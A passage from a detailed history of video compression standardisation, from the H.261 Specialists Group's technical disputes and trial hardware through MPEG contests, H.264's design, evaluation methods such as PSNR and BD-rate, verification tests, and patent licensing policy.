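The group responded by making the quantiser adjustable. It agreed on a range of step sizes, eventually 2 to 62, and on codes to indicate the current step to the decoder. Each manufacturer could then choose the best step for each part of a picture. RM7 normally set the step once for each group of 33 macroblocks. Quarter CIF (QCIF), a smaller format of 176 × 144 pixels, has only three such groups, so RM7 controlled the flow of bits badly there. At Oslo, the members decided to allow a change every 11 macroblocks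 in later simulations, which gave the encoder nine chances per QCIF picture instead of three.

The group settled a dispute about picture size by putting the burden of proof on those who wanted a new format. Japan, Canada and several American companies wanted a third format with 4/9 of the pixels of CIF, which they expected to make equipment cheaper. The European members feared that it would lower the quality of international calls. Simulations did not help much, because the European results favoured full CIF, the Japanese results were ambiguous and the two sides had no common method of comparison. In Paris, the group decided to keep its two existing formats unless somebody produced "firm, convincing evidence" by the next meeting. Nobody did, so the group left out the third format.

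The best-performing option could also be rejected. H.261 has a loop filter, which slightly blurs the predicted patch so that coding noise does not carry over from one picture to the next. Japanese members tested an adaptive filter that improved the SNR by 0.3 to 0.6 dB over the one in RM5. In Florida, a small group accepted that the adaptive filter performed better but chose the simpler one. It found that the simpler filter did almost as well if the decoder cleaned up the picture afterwards. The adaptive filter also needed more complicated hardware and was more vulnerable to small calculation errors.

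Sometimes the chairman had to decide. At Oslo, members needed a code that would let the decoder correct transmission errors. Japan proposed one with 18 check bits in every 511, and the United States proposed a Reed–Solomon code. The United Kingdom withdrew a third proposal to make a compromise easier. Members generally agreed that the American code was better at correcting isolated errors and bursts together, but the Japanese and European members thought it would take too long to build. The American delegate strongly disagreed. Okubo, the chairman, who was himself from NTT, chose the Japanese code for the trial hardware.

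The technical work had narrowed the dispute to two options with known strengths, but deciding how much error correction would justify a delay still required judgement.

### Trial hardware in several countries

A simulation runs on a short, stored clip, and the same laboratory usually writes both the encoder and the decoder. If its engineers misread the specification, they may make the same mistake in both and never notice. The group therefore encouraged members to build programmable equipment, called Flexible Hardware, that could run the codec in real time. Five projects took part: two in Japan, one in France, one in the United Kingdom, and one spanning West Germany and the Netherlands.

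The engineers first tested the decoders separately. They used a prepared stream of bits that should produce a 4.6-second synthetic moving pattern, and four of the codecs decoded it correctly. They then connected codecs that different teams had designed. By March 1988, they had made four such connections (CCITT's *Summary of Final Meetings of WP XV/1 and SGXV* (1988)):

| Projects connected | Connection |
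|---|---|
| United Kingdom and Japan | Side by side in the United Kingdom |
| The two Japanese projects | Side by side |
| France and the United Kingdom | By satellite |
| France and Japan | By satellite, with the Japanese codec in the United Kingdom |

All four confirmed basic compatibility. At the Paris meeting that September, members watched a live video conference with Ipswich that linked the French and British codecs at 384 kbit/s.

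The trial hardware also exposed a problem with the code table, which could not express the largest coefficients in blocks sent without prediction. A completely white block has an average-brightness coefficient of 8 × 255 = 2,040. With a step size of 4, the encoder would have had to send 2,040 / 4 = 510, which was beyond the table's range, so it clipped the value. The group later gave this coefficient a fixed step size of 8 and its own 8-bit code. The largest number to send was then 2,040 / 8 = 255, which fits in 8 bits.

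The trial codecs coped with transmission errors better than the members had expected, even though they had no special protection, which strengthened the case for a fairly simple error-correcting code. Hardware measurements also showed that the code tables for coefficients and motion vectors were close to the best possible, but those for block types needed changes.

In Florida, the members decided that before finishing the Recommendation they needed one successful combination of an independently developed encoder and decoder. This was a low threshold. It could show that two teams understood the text in the same way, but both teams had probably sat through the discussions that produced it. An outsider with only the document might still have misread it. A Finnish observer also wanted the group to verify picture quality, delay and other matters that users would care about, but the members thought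 that other CCITT groups should do this.

### Why two correct decoders could drift apart

The hardest technical problem came from the inverse DCT, the calculation that turns coefficients back into pixels. Its cosines are mostly irrational numbers, so every chip has to approximate them, and two chips can get different results without either being faulty. If the exact value of a pixel correction is 3.5, one chip may calculate 3.4999 and round it to 3, while another calculates 3.5001 and rounds it to 4.

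A difference of one brightness level is invisible in a single picture. But if the encoder contains one of these chips and the decoder the other, their copies of the picture no longer match, a problem engineers call inverse-DCT mismatch. The next prediction then starts from different values, and each new correction can add another small error. Errors that tend in the same direction build up until a viewer can see them.

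DCT chip manufacturers rejected the obvious remedy, a single chip design for everyone, when they met at Martlesham in May 1988, because they had already developed their own designs and wanted to be able to improve them. The group instead defined an ideal inverse DCT and limited how far a real one could deviate from it. A manufacturer would run a large set of random test blocks through its design and compare the output with the ideal result. One university's new fast algorithm had a mean square error of 0.029, above the provisional limit of 0.02, but met the other limits.

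The group finalised this specification in Florida and supplied the program that generates the random blocks, so that everyone would test with the same data. The American engineering institute IEEE planned to do the same in its own standard because its policy was to standardise performance, not design.

Small errors could still accumulate, so the encoder also had to send every part of the picture afresh at regular intervals. The group first required this at least once every 128 coded pictures. At Oslo, it raised the limit to 132 so that an encoder could comply by refreshing three macroblocks per picture. A CIF picture has 396 macroblocks, so refreshing them all at that rate takes exactly 132 pictures, slightly more than the original limit allowed.

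Even an accurate chip could not avoid the problem completely, because when the exact answer lies halfway between two whole numbers, the smallest error decides which way it rounds. In November 1989, Japan proposed a partial remedy, later nicknamed "oddification", in which the decoder makes the coefficients odd before it applies the inverse DCT. If a block has only an average-brightness coefficient F, every pixel correction is F / 8. This lies halfway between two whole numbers only when F is 4, 12, 20 and so on, so it never does when F is odd.

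Ties can still occur with several coefficients, because some other coefficients also add or subtract exactly one eighth of their value. If one of them is 3 and the average-brightness coefficient is 9, some pixels receive a correction of (9 + 3) / 8 = 1.5, which is a tie. According to Reader, mismatch was the only problem with the field trials that members reported at the group's final meeting. The members adopted oddification and passed the unsolved part of the problem on to ISO and the IEEE.

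### One Recommendation instead of two

The group worked first on the higher of its two ranges of bit rates, n × 384 kbit/s (with n from 1 to 5). The lower range was m × 64 kbit/s (with m either 1 or 2). In April 1988, its parent bodies in Geneva accepted a text for the higher range, called H.261. They included it in the *Blue Book*, the set of Recommendations for the CCITT's plenary assembly in Melbourne that November.

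At the Geneva meetings, British Telecom argued that the group should next aim for a single Recommendation covering video rates from 40 to 1,856 kbit/s. Otherwise, the CCITT might end up with two standard codecs that could run at the same bit rate but could not decode each other's pictures. This could happen if the lower range grew to six 64 kbit/s channels, which also make 384 kbit/s.

The parent bodies did not fully accept this proposal. They told the group to seek "(a) common algorithm(s)", leaving open whether there would be one or several, and to consider how different codecs might communicate. The Specialists Group had also been divided in The Hague the month before, when its European members thought a single p × 64 kbit/s codec (with p from 1 to 30) was practical and its American and Japanese members did not. The group had agreed that it lacked evidence and asked for more simulations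 before September.

In Paris, the Japanese and American members still wanted to finish the n × 384 codec first. They said customers had been waiting for it and critics accused the group of producing nothing. They also argued that manufacturers could not build a codec from the 1988 text because it left too many items under study. The European draft for new trial hardware, CCITT's *Specification for p\*64 kbit/s Flexible Hardware* (1988), supports this last complaint. It built on the 1988 H.261 text but still listed the range of motion vectors, the number of quantisers and the coding of coefficients as "under study".

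The European members replied that the improvements in RM5 had made an early single standard possible. They said two Recommendations a year apart would confuse the market and create the incompatibility that British Telecom had warned about. They also had their own interests, since Europe was much more concerned with 64 kbit/s than with 384 kbit/s.

The group chose the single codec and set a deadline of the end of 1989, although Japan said it still had to confirm the plan at home. The common reference model made this easier to accept, because members could see the low-rate codec improving and test it at other rates. After the decision, they watched RM6 run at 300 kbit/s to 2 Mbit/s in Florida. They generally felt that a codec optimised for low rates might not need separate optimisation for high ones, which supported the choice. The completed p × 64 Recommendation of 1990 kept the number H.261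 and replaced the unfinished text of 1988.

### The size of the effort

The Specialists Group worked from December 1984 to the end of 1989. It had held 16 meetings by June 1989 and planned a seventeenth for that autumn. Its numbered documents reached at least 559. Its workload grew towards the end, from 29 regular papers at The Hague in March 1988 to 54 at Oslo a year later.

The participant lists for the March, September and December 1988 meetings contain 34, 40 and 39 people. The members came from 11 countries, and Finland sent an observer to the last two meetings. Participants came from telephone companies, equipment makers and research laboratories, including competitors such as PictureTel and Compression Labs.

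A typical meeting lasted four days. If attendance at the other meetings was similar, the members spent about 2,400 person-days in meetings, or roughly ten years of one person's working time. This estimate leaves out the simulations and the five hardware projects, which probably took far more work.

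## 1988 to 2003: calls for proposals, the Joint Video Team and H.264

Unlike the group that wrote H.261, MPEG held public contests, known as calls for proposals. In such a call, a committee publishes the standard's requirements and how it will test the candidates, and organisations submit their codecs by a deadline. Companies that took no part in earlier work can enter, so this later history is better evidence than the history of H.261 on whether companies without a shared project can agree on a method.

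Sikora calls the two stages of such work the competitive phase, in which laboratories try to beat each other, and the collaborative phase, in which they improve one common model.

MPEG held its first contest in October 1989 at JVC's site in Kurihama, Japan. Fifteen proposers brought tapes of clips compressed to 900 kbit/s, with a description of each method and an estimate of its complexity. MPEG's own experts viewed the clips. The best pictures came from motion-compensated prediction followed by the DCT, as in H.261, and MPEG based its first common model largely on H.261. The finished standard, MPEG-1, was mainly for video on discs.

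MPEG also formalised the repeated experiments of the H.261 years and called them core experiments. Each core experiment changed one feature of the common model and kept everything else fixed. At least two companies had to report similar gains before the feature could enter the standard.

### Thirty proposals at Kurihama

The next contest was for television. MPEG wanted a format for broadcasting and discs, and the CCITT wanted one for ATM, a new kind of network that carries data in small packets. Okubo chaired the CCITT's group, which worked with MPEG. The two committees published the result as a common text with two names, MPEG-2 video and H.262.

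The committees planned for collaboration before they knew whose proposals would do well. The CCITT group's papers from before the tests included a request that proposers provide good documentation "to make convergence easier after the Kurihama tests".

The tests took place in November 1991, again at JVC. According to CCITT's *Report of the Fourth Meeting of the Experts Group* (1991), there were thirty proposals. But all of them used motion-compensated prediction. Some then applied the DCT, and others used sub-band filters or wavelets, which separate coarse from fine detail across the whole picture instead of block by block.

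Viewers judged three clips at 4 Mbit/s and four at 9 Mbit/s by the double-stimulus continuous quality-scale method. A viewer sees the original clip and the coded clip in random order, without knowing which is which, and then sees both again. The viewer marks each on a continuous scale from bad to excellent. The score is the difference between the two marks, which largely cancels out the effect of a harsh viewer marking both clips down.

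The organisers averaged the scores and ranked the proposals separately for 525-line and 625-line television. They then used Duncan's method, a statistical procedure, to find the leading proposals whose averages were too close to separate, so the viewing test produced a group of good candidates rather than a single winner.

Viewers' scores could rank codecs within one test, but they were harder to use as an absolute measure. One goal was to match the quality of ordinary analogue television at 3 to 5 Mbit/s, but nobody had established where ordinary television fell on the scale. Ali Tabatabai of the American company Bellcore presented a paper in which pictures coded at 4 Mbit/s looked better on average than American analogue television. But its average scores differed from those in the draft test report even for the same coded picture, so scores from different tests could not safely be compared.

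The complexity ranking caused more disagreement. A sub-group led by Geoffrey Morrison of British Telecom began to rank the proposals by how hard they would be to build, but its assessors differed significantly and had to continue by correspondence. They completed the ranking in Singapore in January 1992. The committee had commissioned the ranking without agreeing how much weight to give it, and according to CCITT's *Report of the Fifth Meeting of the Experts Group* (1992), the sub-group then asked MPEG's video experts to explain how they would use the results.

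### From a ranking to a test model

After the viewing tests, each proposer had ten minutes to introduce a design. Three groups then examined the proposals in detail and tabulated their methods and features. Participants generally felt that the common model, now called a test model, could start from the MPEG-1 format with a simple change for interlaced television. The contest had thirty entries, but it led to an extension of the existing design, and proposers had to show that their ideas improved it.

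The CCITT members wanted the core experiments to be specific enough that "independent laboratories will obtain the same results". This was stricter than asking a second laboratory to confirm that a feature helped. In the H.261 work, two groups' results for the two-dimensional code had both counted as support, although their ranges did not overlap.

The members hoped to define the test model in Singapore but could not agree on one. They settled for a list of twelve experiments and a "simulation framework", which combined the MPEG-1 format with several provisional additions. One experiment was on alternatives to the DCT, so even the choice of transform was still formally open. The CCITT report does not call these core experiments, because a core experiment needs a test model to measure against. The committees later agreed on a test model, and its fifth version, TM5, became the usual reference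 encoder for MPEG-2.

One of the hardest disputes in Singapore was over B pictures. An encoder predicts a B picture from both an earlier and a later picture. This saves bits, especially when the camera pans or zooms, but the encoder has to wait for the later picture. At 25 pictures a second, a single B picture between two others adds at least 40 milliseconds of delay. The delay doesn't matter for a film on a disc, but it makes conversation harder in a video call. Morrison's sub-group also doubted that cheap equipment needed B pictures and asked for further study of a test model without them.

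### Profiles and levels

Both sides were right about their own products, so more experiments could not settle that dispute. Members at the Singapore meeting considered three ways to structure a standard for many uses. In a single standard, every decoder could decode every bitstream. In a toolkit, each industry would pick the tools it needed, and its decoders might not be able to decode other industries' bitstreams. The intermediate option was a toolkit with as large a common core as possible. The members aimed for the single standard but expected to end up with the intermediate option.

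MPEG-2 put this into practice with profiles and levels. A profile is a set of coding tools that a decoder must support, and a level limits the picture size and the amount of data. The Main profile includes B pictures, which the Simple profile leaves out. Levels let MPEG-2 cover high-definition television, since a cheap decoder for ordinary television did not have to handle the larger pictures. As Sikora notes, this extension made a planned MPEG-3 unnecessary.

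H.264 has the same structure. The 2003 version has a Baseline profile, suited to video calls and mobile phones, which excludes B pictures. Some members also hoped to make this profile royalty-free. The Main profile, suited to broadcasting, supports B pictures, interlaced video and a more efficient but slower method of coding the bits. An Extended profile adds tools for streaming.

The levels could also accommodate regional differences. Level 3 allows up to 1,620 macroblocks (the 16 × 16 pixel squares used in H.261) per picture and up to 40,500 per second. European television, at 720 × 576 pixels and 25 pictures a second, has 1,620 macroblocks per picture and 40,500 per second. American television, at 720 × 480 pixels and 30 pictures a second, has 1,350 per picture and also 40,500 per second. Level 3 therefore covered both systems, whereas the H.261 group had needed a special picture format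 to handle the difference.

Two products can both conform to H.264 and still be unable to exchange video if they support different profiles. The Baseline profile has some tools for handling transmission errors that the Main profile lacks, so a Main decoder cannot decode every Baseline bitstream. If every dispute ended in a new profile, the standard would break up into regional or industry versions, as H.120 had. Profiles are a good compromise only while they are few and share most of the design.

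### H.263 and the call for H.26L

The CCITT, by then renamed ITU-T, finished the technical work on H.263 in 1995. H.263 kept the structure of H.261 and gave better picture quality at very low bit rates. Motion vectors could point to positions halfway between pixels, and an optional mode allowed four vectors per macroblock. In 1998, a revision called H.263+ added a dozen further annexes, most of them optional coding modes.

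The same experts, now the Video Coding Experts Group (VCEG), were already planning a new design called H.26L. Gary Sullivan of PictureTel chaired the group, and Keiichi Hibi of Sharp led the H.26L work. In *Draft call for proposal for H.26L video coding*, Hibi (1997) asked for better picture quality at low bit rates, short delays, simple encoders and decoders, and resistance to transmission errors.

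Hibi expected the group to merge the proposals into one "super" algorithm. A proposal therefore did not have to meet every requirement, and the group would consider ideas that arrived after the deadline. This made it worthwhile to enter with one good component, even for a university that could not have developed a complete product.

VCEG discussed the draft at Eibsee in Germany in December 1997, where 43 experts also reviewed early ideas. Sullivan (1998), in *Report of the Third Meeting (Meeting C)*, recorded how they reacted to each:

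| Idea | Evidence presented | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from as many as 50 stored pictures | Gains of about 1.5 dB | High interest, but concern about memory and computation |
| Adapt the quantiser | A benefit of about 30 per cent | Keen interest, with a request for other laboratories to check it |
| Store a picture of the background | Little improvement | Not enough evidence |
| Signal motion more briefly when no coefficients follow | About 0.5 per cent fewer bits | Little enthusiasm |
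| Let the encoder redefine the format as it runs | No measured benefit recorded | Little interest without more justification |

The concern about memory was reasonable. Fifty uncompressed CIF pictures take about 7.6 million bytes, which was a lot for a cheap videophone in 1997. H.264 eventually allowed at most sixteen stored pictures, and fewer at many combinations of level and picture size.

### Four proposals in Seoul

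ITU-T issued the call in early 1998, and VCEG evaluated the responses in Seoul that November. Sullivan (1998), in *Draft Meeting Report of the Sixth Meeting (Meeting F)*, listed 42 experts and four proposals, far fewer than at Kurihama. The proposals came from Telenor of Norway, Nokia of Finland, the University of Strathclyde, and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg with the American company 8x8.

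Vector quantisation was among the proposals, twelve years after the H.261 group had dropped it. Hibi (1998), in *Summary of the technical evaluation of H.26L proposals*, described the Strathclyde codec as using blocks from 4 × 4 to 32 × 32 pixels, with a codebook of 256 entries for each size. It sent 20 bits per block: 8 for the codebook entry, 6 for the average brightness and 6 for the contrast. That is 0.02 bits per pixel for the largest block but 1.25 for the smallest, so the method suited smooth areas and low bit rates, and at low rates it beat the comparison codec.

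Nokia and Erlangen proposed affine motion. An ordinary motion vector only shifts a patch. An affine model calculates the source position (x′, y′) of each pixel (x, y) as

x′ = a + bx + cy and y′ = d + ex + fy,

so the six numbers a to f can also describe rotation, zooming and shearing. Nokia applied this to separate regions of the picture. Erlangen and 8x8 made 32 warped copies of earlier pictures, kept ten ordinary ones as well, and let each macroblock choose among them.

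Telenor's proposal was the most conventional. Bjontegaard (1998), in *Response to Call for Proposals for H.26L*, called it an evolution from H.263. It predicted motion in blocks of 16 × 16, 8 × 8 or 4 × 4 pixels, used one code table for everything and replaced the 8 × 8 DCT with a 4 × 4 transform in whole numbers. The transform turns four pixels, a to d, into four coefficients, A to D. To calculate a coefficient, the encoder multiplies each pixel by the weight in that coefficient's row and adds up the results:

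| Coefficient | Weight of a | Weight of b | Weight of c | Weight of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| B | 17 | 7 | −7 | −17 |
| C | 13 | −13 | −13 | 13 |
| D | 7 | −17 | 17 | −7 |

For example, the pixels 10, 12, 14 and 16 give A = 676, B = −116, C = 0 and D = −8. The decoder recovers the first pixel from 13A + 17B + 13C + 7D = 6,760, which is 676 × 10. The scaling factor is always 676 in each direction, and the decoder removes it later. Every decoder performs the same whole-number calculation, so two correct decoders get the same result. This solved the mismatch problem that had troubled the H.261 engineers until the end of their work.

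VCEG adopted its first draft design in August 1999, with Telenor's proposal as its core. The table compares the four proposals with the H.264 standard of 2003.

| Proposer | What H.264 kept | What H.264 left out |
|---|---|---|
| Telenor | Motion blocks of several sizes; a 4 × 4 whole-number transform; prediction from neighbouring pixels in several directions | The single code table for all data |
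| Strathclyde | Splitting the picture into blocks of different sizes, which Telenor also proposed | Vector quantisation |
| Nokia | Directional prediction, which Telenor also proposed | Affine motion; codebooks for the residual |
| Erlangen and 8x8 | A choice among several earlier pictures | Warped copies of those pictures |

The Seoul summary still listed affine motion and vector quantisation as areas of interest, so the group must have dropped them later. It also listed simplification ("back to basics") as a goal, which probably counted against both techniques. They added work for the decoder or encoder, and the simpler Telenor design already performed well.

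The collaborative phase changed even the parts that survived. Engineers from Nokia, Microsoft and Sharp helped to replace the numbers 13, 17 and 7 in Telenor's transform with 1 and 2, so that a processor could do the calculation with 16-bit instead of 32-bit arithmetic. Nokia had competed against that transform in 1998.

### PSNR, common test conditions and BD-rate

The experts measured most of these changes by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), the measure that the H.261 engineers called simply SNR. It can also be written as

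PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the original and decoded pixels.

Even this formula leaves open how to average across pictures. If one picture in a clip has a PSNR of 40 dB and the next has 30 dB, the average of the two figures is 35 dB. Averaging the squared errors first and then converting to decibels gives 32.6 dB. Two laboratories could therefore report results 2.4 dB apart for identical pictures. That difference is large by the rule of thumb that members used at the 1991 meetings, which equated 0.5 dB with about 10 per cent of the bits.

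Common test conditions remove such differences by fixing the clips, picture sizes, picture rates, bit rates and measures that every proposer must use. Some rules close loopholes. The first picture of a clip has no predecessor, so it takes many bits, and a good first picture improves the prediction of later ones. At Eibsee, a small group recommended that the first picture use no more bits than the line could carry in one second, which is 24,000 bits at 24 kbit/s. Proposers would also subtract those bits from the clip's total, so they could not improve the later pictures by leaving the first picture's bits uncounted.

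The choice of clips also matters, because a codec may do well on a talking head and badly on fast motion. The experts at Eibsee added clips of sign language and of people walking in and out of the picture.

The comparison codec, or anchor, needs as much care as the clips. Sullivan reported a suggestion that VCEG try to improve its H.263 test model by at least 1 dB through better encoding decisions, without changing the format. By the rule of thumb, a 1 dB gain is equivalent to using about 20 per cent fewer bits. A proposer who compared a carefully tuned new codec with the untuned anchor could have claimed a 20 per cent gain for a format that was no better. Some members at the meeting questioned the quality of the anchor.

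A codec also has a different PSNR at each bit rate, so a comparison produces two curves instead of two numbers. In 2001, Bjontegaard proposed a way to reduce them to one figure, which engineers now call BD-rate, for Bjøntegaard delta rate (the original spelling of the name). Each codec encodes a clip at four or more settings. An engineer fits a smooth curve, normally a cubic polynomial, that gives the logarithm of the bit rate R as a function of the PSNR, Q. The average gap between the curves, over the range of quality that both codecs cover, is

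D = 1/(Q₂ − Q₁) × ∫ [log₁₀ R_new(Q) − log₁₀ R_old(Q)] dQ, from Q₁ to Q₂,

and BD-rate = (10ᴰ − 1) × 100 per cent.

In this example, both codecs encode the same clip at four bit rates:

| Bit rate (kbit/s) | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSNR of old codec (dB) | 30 | 33 | 36 | 39 |
| PSNR of new codec (dB) | 33 | 36 | 39 | 42 |

The shared range runs from 33 to 39 dB. At 36 dB, the old codec needs 800 kbit/s and the new one 400, so the gap in log bitrate is log₁₀ 400 − log₁₀ 800 = 2.602 − 2.903 = −0.301. The gap is the same throughout the range, so the integral over 6 dB is −1.806, and dividing by 6 gives D = −0.301. Since 10⁻⁰·³⁰¹ = 0.50, the BD-rate is −50 per cent, which means the new codec needs half as many bits for the same PSNR.

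The logarithm makes the calculation compare ratios. Without it, saving 100 kbit/s at the highest rate would count as much as saving 100 kbit/s at the lowest, although in this example the first saves a sixteenth of the bits and the second saves half.

Because BD-rate is an average, it can still hide large differences between codecs. If a new codec needs half the bits in the lower half of the quality range and twice the bits in the upper half, the log-bitrate gaps of −0.301 and +0.301 cancel and the BD-rate is zero. The codecs would look equal although neither is a good substitute for the other, so engineers still need to see the curves.

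### Where PSNR and viewers disagree

BD-rate is also only as reliable as the quality measure it uses. Bjontegaard found that the 4 × 4 transform barely improved measured quality, but most clips looked better because there was less noise around moving edges. If the group had relied on PSNR alone, it would have had little reason to adopt the smaller blocks apart from simpler arithmetic.

The disagreement arises because PSNR depends on the mean squared error (MSE) over the whole picture, regardless of where the errors are. If every pixel is wrong by 2 brightness levels, the MSE is 4 and the PSNR is 42.1 dB. If one pixel in 64 is wrong by 16 levels and the rest are perfect, the MSE is 256 / 64 = 4, and the PSNR is again 42.1 dB. Few viewers would notice the first fault, but the errors in the second case could form a visible fringe around a speaker's head.

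Researchers have tried to build better measures. The *Final Report from the Video Quality Experts Group* describes a test of ten models that predicted viewers' opinions, each submitted by a different proponent. Eight independent laboratories collected more than 26,000 scores to test the models, using 20 source clips and 16 video systems. No model was good enough to replace human viewers. The codec committees therefore used PSNR for the hundreds of small decisions in the collaborative phase and kept formal viewing tests for the few large ones.

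### The Joint Video Team

MPEG had meanwhile developed its own format for low bit rates, MPEG-4 Part 2, based on H.263. By 2001, it wanted a more efficient format and invited proposals. It compared the candidates in viewing tests that summer, and H.26L performed well enough for MPEG to build on it instead of starting a separate design. In December 2001, VCEG and MPEG formed the Joint Video Team to finish H.26L as a shared standard.

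MPEG could have written a rival standard, since it had many members from broadcasting and consumer electronics. A test that it controlled gave it a reason to accept another organisation's design. The two organisations had also worked together on H.262, and many companies sent engineers to both committees.

The joint design had to serve television as well as video calls, so it supported interlaced video and B pictures, which Telenor had left out in 1998. It also smoothed the edges between blocks with a filter inside the prediction loop, whereas Telenor had filtered only the finished picture.

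The team approved the final draft, Wiegand and Sullivan's *Draft ITU-T Recommendation and Final Draft International Standard of Joint Video Specification* (2003), at a meeting in Pattaya, Thailand, in March 2003. ITU-T approved it in May, and the ISO and IEC ballot succeeded in October. VCEG's December 1997 plan had set final approval for May 2002, so the project finished a year late.

### The verification tests of 2003

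PSNR measurements suggested that H.264 could halve the bit rate of the older standards. MPEG organised formal viewing tests to find out whether people agreed. They took place in November and December 2003 at three laboratories, in Rome, Munich and Gaithersburg, Maryland. Fenimore, Baroncini and colleagues, in *Subjective testing methodology in MPEG video verification*, counted the cases in which H.264 needed at most half as many bits for equal quality:

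| Type of video | Compared with | Bit rates | Share of conclusive cases with at least a doubling of efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small pictures, Baseline profile | MPEG-4 Simple Profile | 24 to 768 kbit/s | 14 of 18 (78 per cent) |
| Small pictures, Main profile | MPEG-4 Advanced Simple Profile | 24 to 768 kbit/s | 18 of 25 (72 per cent) |
| Standard television | MPEG-2 | 1.5 to 6 Mbit/s | about 70 per cent |
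| High definition | MPEG-2 | 6 to 20 Mbit/s | about 44 per cent |

The original gives 18 of 25 cases as 68 per cent, but 68 per cent of 25 is 17, so one of the two figures is wrong. By a lower threshold, H.264 was at least 1.5 times as efficient in 66 of 85 conclusive cases across all the tests, according to TV Technology's *AVC tests completed by MPEG*.

The low figure for high definition results partly from the test design. To confirm a doubling, the testers had to compare one codec with the other at twice the bit rate. The high-definition tests used only 20, 10 and 6 Mbit/s, and one format had only 20 and 10, so few pairs were suitable. The tests of small pictures had more suitable pairs because they used four rates, each double the one below it.

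The television tests compared H.264 with two kinds of MPEG-2 encoder. One, TM5, was about as unrefined as the new H.264 encoders. The others were the best available after nearly a decade of improvement. Oelbaum, Baroncini and colleagues reported in *Subjective Quality Assessment of the Emerging AVC/H.264 Video Coding Standard* that several companies encoded the clips anonymously and the organisers chose the best results. Against this much stronger baseline, H.264 was at least 1.5 times as efficient in 8 of 12 conclusive cases for standard-definition television, and at least 1.7 times as efficient in 7 of 9 for high definition.

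The television tests used the same double-stimulus method as Kurihama, with at least 20 viewers in each test. The organisers converted the difference between the two marks, on a scale of 0 to 100, into a score:

score = 5 − (mark for original − mark for coded clip) / 20.

If a viewer gave the original 85 and the coded clip 65, the score was 4. When viewers preferred the coded clip, the organisers counted the difference as zero. They treated a coded clip with an average score of 4.5 or more as indistinguishable from the original. For the small pictures, the viewers knew the original came first and marked only the coded clip, on a five-point scale.

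The results varied greatly with the clip. For "Mobile", which has slow but complicated motion, H.264 at 1.5 Mbit/s looked as good as MPEG-2 at 6 Mbit/s. For "Husky", which shows a running dog against a detailed background, the codecs differed little at the higher rates. In such clips, the H.264 encoders tended to smooth away too much detail.

The word "conclusive" also needs care, because the organisers treated two average scores as equal if the intervals around them overlapped, and they set each interval at one standard deviation on either side. With 20 viewers, the usual 95 per cent interval is less than half as wide. Fenimore and colleagues justified the wider interval by their experience with repeated tests. For the high-definition data, they also applied a statistical test that does not assume normally distributed scores, and it gave the same result in all 30 comparisons. The wider interval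 seems reasonable, but it also makes H.264 at half the bit rate more likely to count as equal to its rival.

Oelbaum and colleagues name two further limits, which skew the results in opposite directions. The H.264 encoders were only months old and likely to improve. But they did not have to run in real time, so they could try far more combinations of coding options than an encoder for live television could.

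The tests came too late to decide whether H.264 should become a standard, since ITU-T had approved it in May and the ISO and IEC ballot had ended in October. The organisers also belonged to the body that had helped write it, but they used strong rival encoders and published results that in many cases fell short of the advertised doubling, which makes the evidence more credible. The evidence was mainly useful to broadcasters and manufacturers deciding whether to adopt the standard.

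### Conformance bitstreams and reference software

The verification tests measured how well H.264 compressed video. The Joint Video Team also wrote separate conformance tests so that manufacturers could check whether a particular decoder followed the standard. Under the resulting Recommendation, H.264.1, a manufacturer can claim that a decoder conforms if it can properly decode every bitstream that obeys the limits of its profile and level (ITU-T, 2005). An encoder only has to produce valid bitstreams.

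The Joint Video Team's draft *Conformance Testing for ISO/IEC 14496-10* supplies test bitstreams and uses a reference software decoder. A manufacturer runs the bitstreams through its own decoder and compares the output with the reference decoder's. Because H.264 uses whole-number arithmetic, the pictures should match exactly. With H.261, an engineer had to accept small differences and decide whether they were within the permitted error.

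No collection of files can cover every valid bitstream, and ITU-T describes the tests as non-exhaustive. A failed test reveals a fault in the decoder, but one that passes them all may still fail on an unusual combination of features.

The H.264 test files and software nevertheless let an engineer who had never attended a meeting find many misreadings of the standard before selling a product. The H.261 trials had instead relied on teams that took part in the same discussions.

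## Patents and licences from H.261 to the successors of H.264

Even when engineers agree on every detail of a video format, manufacturers may not know whether they can afford to use it. A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention or charge them a royalty for a licence. A patent is essential to a standard if nobody can follow the standard without using the invention. Its owner has a claim on every product that follows the standard, including those of companies that never attended a standards meeting.

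### What the H.261 members promised

In January 1992, a German member of Okubo's group told the others about his patents on hiding transmission errors, which led them to discuss what their patent policy should be. According to CCITT's report of the meeting, Okubo described the practice of the earlier H.261 group. Members had agreed to disclose their patents as soon as they filed them, with a short description if an application was not yet public. They had also agreed to state their licensing policy, which was to license everyone without discrimination, either free or on reasonable terms.

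The H.261 members applied this while they were still choosing methods. In December 1988, the German company AEG described four relevant patents (CCITT's record of the Florida meeting). Three months later, the French laboratory CNET reported four and Bellcore three. Okubo also asked every organisation to check its licensing statement, because H.261 was about to cover more bit rates and an old statement might not apply to the new codec (CCITT's Oslo report).

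By 1992, the members doubted that they could continue in this way. They felt that each organisation would have to think carefully before revealing unpublished applications, and they now shared the work with MPEG. Companies paid no royalties to use H.261, but a licensing company later charged royalties for MPEG-2 of $6 per device that could encode and decode, and $4 per device that could only decode.

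### The common patent policy

ITU, ISO and IEC now have a common patent policy. *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc.* (2013), decided by the US District Court for the Western District of Washington, gives the fullest account of how it worked for H.264. The policy encourages patent owners to disclose relevant patents as early as possible. An owner can then promise free licences, promise licences to everyone on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, or promise neither. If an owner promises neither, the committee must leave the patented method out of the standard. An owner can also limit the promise to companies that will license their own essential patents in return.

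The three organisations do not define "reasonable" or take part in negotiations. According to expert testimony in the case, standards bodies avoid discussing prices partly because they fear breaking competition law. The engineers seldom know which patents affect their work. Gary Sullivan, who co-chaired the Joint Video Team, did not analyse any particular patents while working on H.264. Nineteen companies made "blanket" declarations for H.264, promising licences without listing the patents.

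Patent owners can demand more if the price is left until after a standard is agreed. Suppose a patented method is worth one cent per decoder more than a free alternative. Before the committee decides, the owner cannot expect more than one cent, because the members could choose the alternative. Once millions of decoders use the patented method, a manufacturer that switches would be making decoders that cannot play existing video, so the owner can demand far more. Economists call this hold-up. If many owners do it, their fees add up, a problem called royalty stacking. A typical personal computer uses as many as 90 formal standards, so even modest fees for each could be expensive in total.

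### The free baseline that H.264 did not get

The Joint Video Team tried to avoid the problem for at least part of H.264. Its terms of reference called for "a simple royalty-free baseline profile" that every codec would support. All the technology in it had to be unpatented, covered only by expired patents, or free to license. More advanced profiles could include methods that required a fee.

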